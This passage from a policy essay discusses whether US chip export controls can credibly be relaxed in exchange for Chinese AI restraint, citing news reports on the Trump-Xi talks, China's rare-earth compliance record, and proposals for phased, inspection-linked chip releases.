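A promise to relax chip controls in return for restraint is believable only if the controls depend on what China does about AI. So far they have depended mostly on other things. The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent pushed for the November rule for months, but sceptical advisers and Trump's wish for good relations with Xi delayed it. GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* says the rule was meant to calm a public outcry over Nvidia's links to companies suspected of diverting chips. If that is right, China could comply fully with an AI agreement and still lose access to chips because of a scandal in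 the United States.

Chinese analysts don't seem to expect lasting relief from American chip controls. A research centre at Fudan University sees the selective approval of chip sales as a compromise between keeping the Chinese market and keeping China behind, rather than a softening of American policy. GZERO Media thinks the next president, like Trump, will struggle to combine tough controls with warmer relations. An agreement that depended on Trump's relationship with Xi might not survive either of them leaving office.

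China's record on trade promises isn't reassuring either. It had announced that it was relaxing its restrictions on rare-earth exports, but in May 2026, half a year after the truce in Busan, those exports were still about 50% below their level before the restrictions, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Close Beijing Summit* (2026). The H200 chips that Washington had approved hadn't arrived by then either.

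Relief would be more predictable if it followed a formula. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests pegging the quality of exported chips to that of China's own, so that the United States keeps a fixed advantage in compute. Beijing could then predict how the export limit would change. But the rule would reward China for making better chips instead of for slowing its AI, and a fixed American advantage would leave China in the permanent second place that Goldstein and Salib say it won't accept.

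Small steps would probably work better than a grand bargain. Washington could release 100,000 chips every three months, for example, each time inspectors reported that China was keeping to the limit. China would lose the next batch if it cheated. If Washington broke its word, China could resume training after giving up only a few months of progress. Each side would risk less, and both would learn whether the inspections worked.

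Chips suit this kind of exchange better than chipmaking tools because China would keep needing new batches, whereas a lithography machine would go on making chips long after an agreement collapsed. But Beijing has been turning down H200 chips to build its own chip industry, so the concession safest for Washington to offer may be worth little to Beijing, which could ask for the machines instead.
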